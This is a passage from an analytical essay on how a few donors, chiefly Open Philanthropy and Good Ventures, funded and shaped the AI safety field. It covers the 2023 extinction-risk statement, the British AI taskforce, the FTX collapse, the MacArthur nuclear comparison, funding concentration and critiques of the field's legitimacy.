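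Hendrycks had several ties to Open Philanthropy. He won an Open Phil AI Fellowship in 2020, when, according to Open Philanthropy, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt were supervising his doctorate. Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's early advisers, and Song later signed the statement. Open Philanthropy also gave CAIS money in April 2023, the month before the statement came out.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists the names and posts of 50 of its best-known signatories. Twenty-one worked for companies, 22 for universities or public research institutes, and seven for neither, including a congressman and Bill Gates. Only Hendrycks, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio had clearly received donors' money for safety research or training between 2016 and 2021. Anca Dragan, who worked with Russell at CHAI, could be counted as a fourth. Five more worked for OpenAI, which had received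 $30 million from Open Philanthropy, though Sam Altman would have been well known without that grant.

Grants had supported perhaps one in 15 of the best-known signatories. The statement was partly meant to publicize how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and a list of people the same few donors already funded would have been much less convincing.

Geoffrey Hinton, the first name on the list, is the clearest newcomer. He had spent most of his career at the University of Toronto and Google, and became a prominent voice on AI risk only in 2023. Bengio, the second name, is less clearly a newcomer, because he had led research on AI safety since 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) records that $1.6 million of its grant to Mila was for Bengio and his co-investigators.

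In a forum discussion from that time, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier, and thought that an FLI conference had changed his mind. Another gave much of the credit to David Krueger, a graduate student of Bengio's who ran meetings on AI safety at Mila. If these recollections are right, people in the donors' circle had convinced Bengio that safety was worth studying well before he came to see it as urgent because of ChatGPT.

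### The first staff of the British team

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a team to study the most advanced AI models. When the team's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of such models, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate that spring to join. The team published its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) in September, 11 weeks after work began. By then its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience.

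The report lists five places where they had worked: DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, CAIS and CHAI. The last three were funded largely by grants. The Taskforce also announced six partner organisations, and three of these (Redwood, CAIS and ARC Evals) depended on the same donors. A fourth was RAND, an old research institute that Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET, had led since 2022. The other two were Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways to govern new technology.

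The donors' share of the network probably fell as the network grew. In *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the second progress report, Hogarth counted 11 partners in October 2023. By February 2024, the team had become the AI Safety Institute and had more than 20 partners, the newest of which included the companies Fuzzy Labs and Pattern Labs.

The team's early announcements named seven researchers: Krueger, Rajkumar, Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving, Rumman Chowdhury, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield. Tallinn had funded Krueger's research group at Cambridge. Leung came from OpenAI and had earlier helped to run GovAI. Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Irving, who had spent eight years at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, would be a research director. Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, had worked at Twitter. Gal and Summerfield were Oxford professors.

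ARC Evals, which became the independent nonprofit METR at the end of 2023, is hard to categorize. It tested whether a model could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and keep itself running, and it had already done this for OpenAI and Anthropic before they released new systems. It began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Christiano had gained much of his experience at OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team, and donors then paid for him to use it outside the company.

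### How large the donors' share was

Three of the many Senate hearings on AI in 2023, held in March, May and July, had nine witnesses in total. Matheny, Russell and Bengio had led donor-funded work during the trough in attention. Of the others, Altman, Dario Amodei and Christina Montgomery of IBM came from companies, Gary Marcus and Suresh Venkatasubramanian from universities, and Alexandra Reeve Givens from a digital rights group.

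| People active in 2023 | Number | Donor-funded safety work in 2016–2021 | Companies | Universities, without such funding | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leading signatories of the statement | 50 | 3 | 21 | 20 | 6 |
| named researchers in the British team | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| witnesses at three Senate hearings | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows contain very few people, and reclassifying one person in the British row would change the donors' share by 14 percentage points. Bengio and Russell also appear in two rows. The table therefore supports only a rough estimate that donor-funded people were a small minority of the famous names and perhaps a quarter to a third of those whom governments consulted or hired.

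The table also does not separate people who had worried for years from those who had just started. Shane Legg and Dario Amodei had worked on safety at companies since at least 2017, while the Stability AI chief executive Emad Mostaque and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben had no comparable record. Most of the 41 signatories in the company and university columns were probably new to warning about extinction in public, but their jobs alone don't prove it.

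The unnamed staff matter more than the named ones, but there is little good information about them. 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its money from the same donor, says many people in governments' AI safety institutes came from nonprofits and gained their experience through grant-supported fellowships or research programmes, but it gives no figure.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that without its funding, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help and policymakers would have moved more slowly. He credited grantees with a part in the British summit, President Biden's executive order on AI and a first meeting of American and Chinese scientists on AI safety, but said the funder's role in such events was sometimes modest.

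The best evidence for Berger's view is how little time passed between ChatGPT's release and the summit in November 2023. In February 2024 the British institute had 23 technical researchers and said its team had a combined 168 years of experience with advanced AI. If both figures describe the same people, they averaged about seven years each, so a typical recruit had started around 2016 or 2017. No training scheme launched after ChatGPT could have produced researchers with that much experience by the summit.

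This proves only that experienced people had to exist already, and companies had trained many of them. But most safety specialists worked outside companies. Even counting all of Anthropic's roughly 40 staff, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic employed at most 80 of the 277 technical researchers on McAleese's 2022 list. The rest worked at nonprofits and universities or independently, and grants paid for much of that work.

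Some of these people were independent of AI companies, which also mattered because the Taskforce wanted a neutral body to test models, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". The Taskforce could hire company researchers, as it did with Irving, but a government that could learn only from company staff would have struggled to judge what they told it. ARC Evals and Redwood could advise the Taskforce within weeks because they already existed.

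The argument that donors mattered little is strongest for public attention. ChatGPT caused the surge, and Berger was surprised by how interested the public became. Hinton did not need a grant to leave Google and give interviews. The heads of the AI companies had their own reasons to talk about the danger, and reporters would have quoted them with or without CAIS. If Hendrycks had not organised a statement, somebody else could have, since FLI had published its letter calling for a pause only two months earlier. Donors also funded FLI, but a letter needs little more than a website and contacts.

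The early research that donors funded was also less useful in 2023 than its funding would suggest. The British team wanted people who could test language models, red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses) and examine their inner workings. MIRI's mathematical research, which Open Philanthropy had doubted from the start, did not help with any of this. Learning from human preferences, the safety method that ChatGPT depended on, came mostly from company teams.

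Still, researchers can learn from research that fails. Redwood did not succeed in making a language model follow one rule without exception, but the people who tried knew how to attack a model, a skill governments wanted two years later. The same is true of Hendrycks, whose fellowship research was on measuring how models perform in unfamiliar situations. On this evidence, donors got better value from people and organisations than from particular results.

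Without the donors, the public argument of 2023 would most likely have gone much the same way for its first few months. The British government would probably still have created some kind of AI team, because Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, wanted one. The team would have started more slowly, with more staff from companies and security consultancies, and it might have paid less attention to loss of control over AI. The delay might have been several months or a couple of years, and nobody has a good way to tell which. A year's delay would have mattered little if the government could catch up later, but a great deal if transformative AI might be close, as Open Philanthropy believed.

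### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Donor funding was also insecure. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the Future Fund to reduce threats to humanity's long-term future. McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million for AI safety by August. That is more than half of Open Philanthropy's awards for all of 2021, as estimated from Grilo's trend line, so the field seemed to have gained a second very large donor.

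FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its founder later went to prison for fraud. Many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return the money. Berger wrote that grantees had made decisions based on promises FTX never kept, or on money they then had to give back. Someone who left a job that September to live on a one-year grant might have had no job, no grant and a debt by December.

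Open Philanthropy had made plans that relied on FTX money, though it had never taken any itself. Its staff had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, a prediction that Berger called very wrong. After FTX collapsed, they cut their estimate of all future giving to prevent global catastrophes by more than half.

Open Philanthropy was short of money at the same time. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. It paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and lifted the pause only in early 2023. Cryptocurrencies and technology shares both fell in 2022, so having donors with different sources of wealth protected the field less than one might have expected.

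Several donors filled part of the gap. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants and supported some of them. However, it focused mainly on hiring in 2023, and its grants to reduce catastrophic risks had not grown much by March 2024. Tallinn's giving grew faster. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave roughly $18 million in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that Tallinn mostly funded, had about $5 million to give and received about 600 applications. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund still expected a shortfall of $450,000 a month.

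The field got through the FTX collapse fairly well. Redwood, CAIS and ARC Evals were all working with the British government ten months after the bankruptcy, and McAleese's count of technical researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. But the collapse was a mild test, because the Future Fund had lasted nine months, so few groups had built their budgets around it, and the largest donor was damaged but did not leave.

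### When the largest donor leaves

In another field, the MacArthur Foundation, a large foundation based in Chicago, had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. Its grants supported research centres, university programmes and campaign groups. In February 2021 it told grantees that it was leaving the field.

MacArthur provided a large share of private funding for nuclear security, though estimates differ. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used data from a network of peace and security funders to show that MacArthur gave about $15 million of the $47 million that private donors spent each year, a little under a third. MacArthur's own estimate was around 45 per cent, perhaps because it used a narrower definition of the field.

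A review MacArthur commissioned found no clear path from its grants to the results it wanted in the time it had allowed, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association objected that work on reducing nuclear danger had been going on since the 1960s, and that five or ten years was too short to judge it. Open Philanthropy was far more patient with MIRI. By MacArthur's standard, it could easily have given up on AI safety around 2019.

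A year after MacArthur's announcement, Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Krepon had already written in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that the foundation was leaving at a bad time, with Washington's relations with Beijing and Moscow strained. Public attention returned to nuclear weapons just as the largest donor to nuclear security work was leaving, which is close to what would have happened to AI safety if Open Philanthropy had withdrawn in 2021.

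MacArthur left gradually, with three years' notice and about $30 million in final grants. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's 2023 exit grant to CAIS covered about one year.

Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million a year, so Toma expected the field's total income to stay roughly level until the end of 2023. Toma expected it then to fall by about $5 million a year, only a tenth of the total, but still predicted "a massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", arguing that large, flexible, multi-year grants let groups hire and take risks in a way that small ones do not. Toma wanted new donors to join, and so had a reason to describe the situation starkly.

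The outcome of the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal was somewhere between a collapse and a smooth handover. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) drew on interviews with 68 people and looked closely at ten core organisations that MacArthur had tried to preserve. It found that nearly half had secured at least some replacement money. A couple of the ten felt that they or the field were in crisis, most were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation was stable and would adjust. Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called the withdrawal disruptive.

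A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had just entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The same leaders had run the field for decades, and newcomers had found it hard to get established even before funding fell.

Support for nuclear work has not clearly returned to its old level. According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, one group of donors received nearly 500 applications in its first call for proposals and held a second in May 2026. In the first call it awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in promising proposals, or about 8 per cent. Open calls always attract far more requests than they can meet, so this low share is not in itself a sign of desperation. In 2015, when AI safety was gaining money quickly, FLI funded about 7 per cent of what its applicants asked for.

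Losing its main donor would have hurt AI safety more than it hurt the nuclear field. Open Philanthropy supplied about 57 per cent of AI safety's identifiable funding in 2024, by McAleese's count, and probably more in the years when Tallinn was giving less. The nuclear field also had senior people with secure posts, whereas almost everyone in AI safety was a newcomer. By McAleese's straight-line rule, at least four in five of the technical researchers working in 2021 had arrived in the previous five years. If newcomers leave first, most of the field would have left had Open Philanthropy withdrawn in 2021.

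Unlike most nuclear analysts, many of the technical researchers could have found other work in their field. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all hiring and would have taken the better ones. In 2023 the British government could then still have found people who knew how to test a model, but it would have had to hire nearly all of them from the companies whose models it wanted to test.

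## How reliance on one donor affected which work was done

Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety through 2021 and after public attention returned. But a donor that supplies most of a field's money affects the field even if it never leaves, because a few people's views of what is worth doing then decide much of what gets done. How far this happened in AI safety depends partly on how large a share of the funding Open Philanthropy supplied.

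### How concentrated the money was

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which for a group of donors is the sum of the squares of their shares of total giving. One donor giving everything scores 1, and four donors giving a quarter each score 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same score. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18.

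In the comments on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese put AI safety grants in 2024 at $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of this, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million, the US National Science Foundation $10 million and an OpenAI grant programme $9.9 million. Five smaller entries make up the rest.

0.572² + 0.119² + 0.090² + 0.089² + 0.004 for the smaller entries = 0.36

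That is equivalent to 2.8 equal donors, and twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The index depends on which funders it includes. Another reader of the same article had projected $189 million for 2024 by including company safety teams and the British government's AI team, and those figures give an index of 0.25. But some donors in McAleese's table were passing on Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the National Science Foundation's programme and, in 2022, supplied about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's income. If both proportions held in 2024, crediting that money to Open Philanthropy raises the index to 0.40.

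Individual grantees could depend more on one donor than the field as a whole did. Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that grantees often received 80 per cent of their funding from Good Ventures. The index for such a grantee is at least 0.64, however the rest is divided.

Published awards give a rough guide to funding in earlier years. The table counts Open Philanthropy's larger awards in the year it made them. It also counts all of the other donors' money as AI safety spending, which overstates their contribution.

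| Year | Open Philanthropy | Other donors | Index | Index without the largest grantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $39.9m | Tallinn $5m, MIRI's public fundraiser $2.5m | 0.72 | 0.43 (without OpenAI) |
| 2019 | $60.0m | SFF $2m, Long-Term Future Fund $1.3m | 0.90 | 0.45 (without CSET) |
| 2021 | $69.5m | SFF $20m, MIRI's anonymous investor $15.6m, Buterin's gift to MIRI $4.4m, Long-Term Future Fund $3.4m | 0.43 | 0.27 (without CSET) |

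The last figure for 2021 is an estimate. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) projected that the Long-Term Future Fund would spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. The table uses the midpoint of that range, minus the $2.1 million that Tallinn gave the fund through SFF, to avoid counting that money twice.

By this measure the field had almost exactly one donor in 2019, mostly because of a single grant to CSET. Without CSET, the index falls by half. Even so, the lower figures for 2017 and 2019 are above the 2024 figure, so the money was probably more concentrated during the trough than after it.

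The table leaves out Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). If FLI got $250 million from it, Buterin was easily the year's largest donor, and the index with his gift included was about 0.53. But in 2024 McAleese put FLI's yearly grants at only about $5 million, so most of that money had not yet paid for any work. The index measures only dollars, though a donor who doesn't choose which work to fund has much less influence than one whose staff read every proposal.

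### What it means to channel a movement

*Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, examined how foundation grants affected the American civil rights movement. Foundations mostly reacted to protest that was already under way, and they favoured moderate groups and professional organisations with paid staff. Jenkins and Eckert thought the money channelled the movement towards professional work, which helped to secure what protest had won, and did not simply buy the movement off.

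AI safety had no mass protest movement for donors to steer, and by 2014 two institutes had done almost all of the work. Open Philanthropy, which made its first grant in the field in 2015, could therefore influence which organisations came to exist. It could do this through selection, by funding some kinds of work, which then grew. Researchers could also adapt their plans to suit the donor. Selection is visible in the grant lists, but adaptation is much harder to see because there is no published record of the proposals that researchers decided not to write.

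### Theory, machine learning and policy

Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's mathematics would be useful, but at the end of 2016 MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent research project in the field, according to Farquhar's review for the Center for Effective Altruism. Farquhar thought the field needed more senior researchers to work on the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", for variety.

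From 2016 to 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded about $14.8 million to MIRI and about $37 million to recipients that mostly worked with systems that learn from data: CHAI, Redwood Research, the AI Fellowship, Mila and its partners, and Percy Liang's group at Stanford. The balance moved towards machine learning, as the donor's advisers wanted, but MIRI had more money than ever. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that a dominant donor allows only the research it believes in.

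The range of funded topics later narrowed. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 22tom (2024) found that Open Philanthropy made $28 million in technical grants in roughly the first ten months of 2024, with 68 per cent going to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. That share, about $19 million, was more than SFF's total in McAleese's table. The choice was reasonable because governments had just started to want such tests, but if it was a mistake, no other donor was large enough to correct it. Todd reported that most work on agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, no longer met Open Philanthropy's standard for funding.

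A single decision changed policy work more than any other part of the field. Farquhar found that spending on AI strategy had grown by only about 20 per cent in 2016, while the field's total doubled. He suspected this was because nobody had a clear idea of how to train people for such work, and suggested setting up a doctoral or master's course. Two years later Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million, more than eight times what Farquhar had counted for the whole field in 2016.

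The grant to CSET ended the shortage of money for policy work, but it also determined what most new policy work would be about, since CSET was best known for its work on China and computer chips. If there had been ten donors of equal size, some would probably have preferred a centre on international agreements or accident law. No other donor could have paid for a second centre of that size before 2021.

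The kinds of organisation funded changed little. Around 2020 a reader of Open Philanthropy's grant announcements complained that the typical grant for reducing catastrophic risks was still a few million dollars to an academic research group. The reader, who worked on AI risk, had come across only a few papers by holders of the AI Fellowship. The complaint fits channelling theory quite well, because large foundations find universities and institutes the easiest recipients to deal with.

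Work on present harms, such as biased software or lost jobs, is almost entirely missing from these grants, largely because Farquhar and McAleese deliberately left it out of their counts. It also had other funders. Farquhar noticed many people outside the AI safety community moving into near-term policy, and Tallinn paid Faculty AI to study fairness and privacy. Open Philanthropy's dominance therefore did not prevent research on present harms, but it meant that people who cared about both present harms and AI risk had to look for two sets of donors, and probably present themselves differently to each.

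### Research and advocacy

Farquhar noted in early 2017 that hardly anyone was doing outreach on AI safety as a main activity. He thought this was because every organisation was afraid of framing the issue badly, and suggested that someone might fill the gap in the next year or two. Nobody did so on a large scale until about 2023.

Open Philanthropy mostly avoided publicity, and it probably reinforced the organisations' own caution more than it created it. Farquhar described this shared caution before most of the large grants. Anyone who disagreed needed another source of money, and the organisations that did seek publicity had one. FLI had Musk's gift when it made *Slaughterbots*, and MIRI had its cryptocurrency when it turned to warning the public.

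A later critic, who had run a group that lobbied Congress on AI, counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate among the staff who chose the grants. The critic argued that the field already had a dozen good policy ideas but nobody to turn them into bills or persuade legislators to vote for them. In the critic's view, grantmakers favored research because they came from it, understood it and liked the people who did it.

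The ratios depend on one person's judgement of who counts as an academic type, and the critic's group had itself competed for this money. The law also partly explains the shortage of lobbyists. American foundations cannot give to political campaigns and are restricted in how they can support lobbying, so any field that depends on foundation money will have more researchers than lobbyists. The same rules would have applied if ten foundations had funded the field instead of one. They don't explain why donors paid for so little public education, which the law allows. The grantmakers' own preferences are a more likely cause of that.

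### Guessing what the donor wants

In FLI's 2015 competition, some strong proposals disappeared after finalists heard that small requests were more likely to succeed. This is a rare visible example of applicants adapting to a funder. When one donor supplies most of the money, a hint like that can affect everyone in the field at once.

Open Philanthropy's applicants often had little more than hints about how their applications would be judged. The critic of the research grants had spent five years helping American counties award money for homelessness services. Those programmes published their scoring in advance, offering, for example, up to eight points for providing as many apartments as promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. The large AI safety donors used no written scoring for most governance grants. The critic would have refused the job of building up the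 lobbying group, or run the group differently, if the donors had said how many meetings or edited bills they expected.

The critic also looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. A few had worked at ordinary charities, but none seemed to have chosen grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. So an applicant rejected by one funder would probably face reviewers with similar backgrounds at the next.

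Published scoring might not have solved this problem, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a policy paper prevented the way a county can count apartments. A points system would have had to reward something easier to measure, such as citations or meetings, and applicants would then have chased those. MIRI would have scored badly on almost any such list. But scoring would have let applicants see the donor's priorities and argue with them instead of guessing at them.

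The evidence that smaller donors followed Open Philanthropy's lead is mixed. Todd advised donors who wanted to decide quickly to use recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff or Longview's fund. He also thought small donors could find promising new groups that Open Philanthropy had too few staff to notice, and refer them to it. Both suggestions give Open Philanthropy the central role. But Tallinn, the second-largest donor, often chose grants independently. His largest grants in early 2021 were to CFAR, LessWrong and Alpenglow, and SFF gave $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety, plus $1.6 million to its political arm, after Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the center.

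### Good Ventures leaves some areas in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work, which together received less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving and less than 10 per cent of the giving in any one field. It said its leaders did not have the time and energy to engage with so many subjects, and it apologised to the grantees. It also said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect on the value of the work.

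The announcement did not name the areas. Todd, who had just helped to choose SFF's grants, grouped the losses in AI safety under four headings:

- many think tanks that lean Republican, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- questions about what happens if AI safety succeeds, such as whether AI systems could have feelings that matter morally
- the rationalist community, including LessWrong, its parent Lightcone, CFAR and MIRI
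- programmes for high school students, such as Non-Trivial

If Good Ventures withdrew less than a tenth of its AI giving, the loss was probably under $6.4 million a year. But the affected groups lost access to the largest donor in the field. Todd guessed that they could now reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that in SFF's next round they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as the standard for groups that Good Ventures would still support.

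SFF replaced part of the money, giving over $19 million in a round for which it had planned $5 million to $15 million. Lightcone still had a serious shortfall, and Non-Trivial was $1 million short. Rethink Priorities, an effective altruism research group, found some funding for its work on digital minds, but only for the short term. MIRI was in a better position because it was still spending donations from 2021.

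The list shows how far the donor's interests had moved from those of the people who started the field. MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong had supplied many of its early ideas and some of its researchers. Losing right-leaning think tanks mattered because a Republican Congress was likely to listen to them. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser denied that Good Ventures objected to anything even slightly right of centre, but confirmed that it did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy.

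Muehlhauser also explained that silence about such limits keeps people from choosing sensibly how to contribute, because someone who cares about a subject that the "800-pound gorilla funder" will not support might do better to take a well-paid job and donate to it than to work on it. In the online discussion that followed the announcement, Dustin Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had made some people at Open Philanthropy and elsewhere more cautious, and said he had not intended this.

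Being the main donor made Moskovitz less willing to fund strange work, though the field itself had begun as strange work. He wrote that attention, energy and political influence run out sooner than money. People held him responsible for whatever his grantees did, and sometimes for what he declined to fund, because there was hardly anyone else to hold responsible. A donor with a twentieth of the field's money could have paid for an odd project without having to defend it.

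Good Ventures later reversed some of the exclusions. By October 2025 it was again willing to support research on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI followed a few months later. These changes of mind by two people were good news for the grantees, but a research group that has dismissed its staff cannot easily rehire them 16 months later.

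### The case for one large donor

A single donor who understands a subject can fund work that a committee of donors would reject. Open Philanthropy gave CSET five years of funding before CSET had published anything, and it supported MIRI despite poor reviews. Ten smaller donors would each have had to reach the same view separately, and some would have waited for the others. This mattered a good deal in the years when there was no public interest in AI risk to reassure a nervous donor.

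The argument is weaker on speed than it looks, because a staff shortage slowed Open Philanthropy throughout the period. Tallinn and SFF, by contrast, could move millions of dollars after a few recommenders had worked part-time for a month or two. The willingness to back unpopular work also depended on the mood of the people in charge, and in 2024 the same arrangement let them drop such work just as easily.

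Defenders can also point out that the field became much more varied as Open Philanthropy's money arrived. By the end of 2016, according to Farquhar, it had taken on new activities such as ethics research and training in reasoning, and its academic research covered a wide range of subjects. But most of the money for that academic research came through FLI's 2015 round, which was funded mainly by Musk's gift, so the variety supports having several donors more than having one.

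The strongest reply to concerns about relying on one donor is that nobody stopped others from joining. Open Philanthropy had looked for a neglected subject, so it was bound to be a large donor in a field that others ignored. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, disputes this. He said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund the development of SFF's grantmaking system and of Lightspeed Grants, which were meant to make it easy for new donors to give, and had discouraged the work more than once. Another participant in the discussion replied that Tallinn was already paying for these projects, so it was natural to leave them to him. Moskovitz was sorry to hear that staff might have discouraged the work. He had thought more donors were on the way when FTX appeared, and became fixated on the problem after FTX collapsed.

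Grants that exactly cover a group's costs also keep it dependent. One commenter pointed out that a fast-growing company may spend between 20 and 60 per cent of its budget on sales and marketing, whereas a nonprofit that receives $200,000 for work costing $200,000 has nothing left to spend on finding its next donor. General support avoids this in principle, since the recipient may spend it on fundraising. But a group can easily lose the habit of asking many people for money when one or two will give enough. MIRI, which had more than 300 small donors in 2017, stopped holding public fundraisers after 2019 because it no longer needed them.

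### Bringing in other donors

After the 2024 announcement, Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. For its first decade the organisation had concentrated on finding enough good grants for Good Ventures. It then created a team to work with other philanthropists and offered advice to anyone who wanted to give more than $1 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reported surprising early success with this effort. However, the first large fund it ran with other donors was for reducing lead poisoning, not AI work.

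Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as part of the same effort. By May 2026, according to Muehlhauser, it was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some able to give billions of dollars. Good Ventures was still expected to supply about $1 billion in 2026, which is about 56 per cent of the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s total of $1.8 billion for all donors that year. Open Philanthropy's share in 2024 was almost exactly the same. The bulletin's total is rough, but there is little sign that the largest donor's share has fallen.

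If 20 foundations ask the same staff what to fund, funding becomes less concentrated on the Herfindahl index, but the same number of people make the decisions and their time limits all the foundations. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes helped to choose SFF's grants, asked Muehlhauser how Coefficient Giving could have unspent money when Alexander could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million.

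Muehlhauser replied that some groups were looking for other donors, whose money was scarcer, and that some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Others were waiting because staff could not review every grantee's new needs every few months. He also wanted his staff to spend more time finding founders for projects that did not yet exist. That may well be the best use of their time, but it gives the same few people even more influence over what the field does next.

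Other large donors exist. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund has begun making bigger grants. Macroscopic Ventures may give up to $100 million in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. It was one of Anthropic's first investors, under its former name, Center for Emerging Risk Research. Its interests include the welfare of AI systems, a subject Good Ventures dropped in 2024. It has about eight staff, finds most of its grants through its own research, and does not answer most of the proposals it receives.

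## What reliance on a few donors cost in public legitimacy

When AI safety drew little attention, few people outside the field asked who was paying for it. That changed in 2023, when governments began taking the field's advice. Critics looked up the donors and made four main accusations: that the donors represented nobody but themselves, that their grantees passed for independent experts while citing one another, that the donors hid their interests, and that those interests included shares in AI companies that would gain from regulation. The record clearly supports the accusation about representation and partly supports the other three. It contradicts a broader accusation, popular in American politics, that donors manufactured the public's fear of AI.

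### Donors who answered to nobody

"Democratising Risk", a 2021 paper by Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was an early warning from inside the field. They argued that most thinking about existential risk came from a "techno-utopian" outlook, which puts enormous value on a far future full of people and advanced technology. Someone with that outlook may accept heavy sacrifices now to protect that future, while people who don't share it have no say. Cremer and Kemp wanted more varied methods and more democratic decisions about risk.

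Cremer and Kemp said their paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. They said senior scholars told them privately that criticising leading effective altruists could make it impossible to get money from donors such as Open Philanthropy, and that some of these scholars tried to stop them from publishing. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified.

This account comes from two people describing others they did not name. But researchers who expect a donor to punish criticism will keep quiet even if the donor would never do so, and most of them had no second donor of similar size. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied that the story pained him and offered to help fund critical work. A later defender of the movement asked which other critics had suffered for speaking out. The critics answered that there would be few examples because frightened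 people do not publish. That is reasonable, but it means a lack of examples can never count as evidence against their claim.

Cremer also proposed that every organisation name its funders on its website, that grantmakers report conflicts of interest in detail, and that organisations reduce their reliance on the movement's money within five years. By Cremer's account, MacAskill and his team showed no interest in following up on the proposals. The advice about money looked wise after FTX collapsed.

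In a 2024 issue of *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on biased AI systems, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the wish to build artificial general intelligence and the fear of it both come from one family of beliefs that they traced back to eugenics and that includes effective altruism. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a complaint from the same issue that "a small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer scientists can publish.

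Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz funded both safety groups and Anthropic, so Gebru and Torres were right that the same donors supported both AI safety and AI development. But where an idea comes from does not determine whether it is true, and many of the scientists who signed the extinction statement had no connection to these donors.

Defenders of this funding can fairly reply that nobody elects the donors to any charity, and that no government was paying for this work before 2023. That is a good answer for research but a weaker one for policy. A mathematician on a grant imposes nothing on anyone, but when former staff of a donor-funded think tank help write export rules, they affect millions of people who have never heard of the donor and had no say in what the think tank studied.

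### Experts who cited one another

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the AI safety community sustains itself. They treated it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and that members' jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations ensure that their ideas keep reaching the wider debate.

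Open Philanthropy was the main funder of 80,000 Hours and paid for the first MATS cohorts. A student could read career advice from 80,000 Hours, take a local effective altruism group's course, join MATS and then publish on the Alignment Forum, where McAleese found some of the people counted in the estimate of the field's size. When a newspaper later quotes the former student alongside a forecaster and a think tank analyst, readers may take them for three independent experts.

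While praising grantmakers, 80,000 Hours told people considering the job that anyone who reads mainstream coverage of an alarming development in AI will probably find a quote from someone whose work depends on grants.

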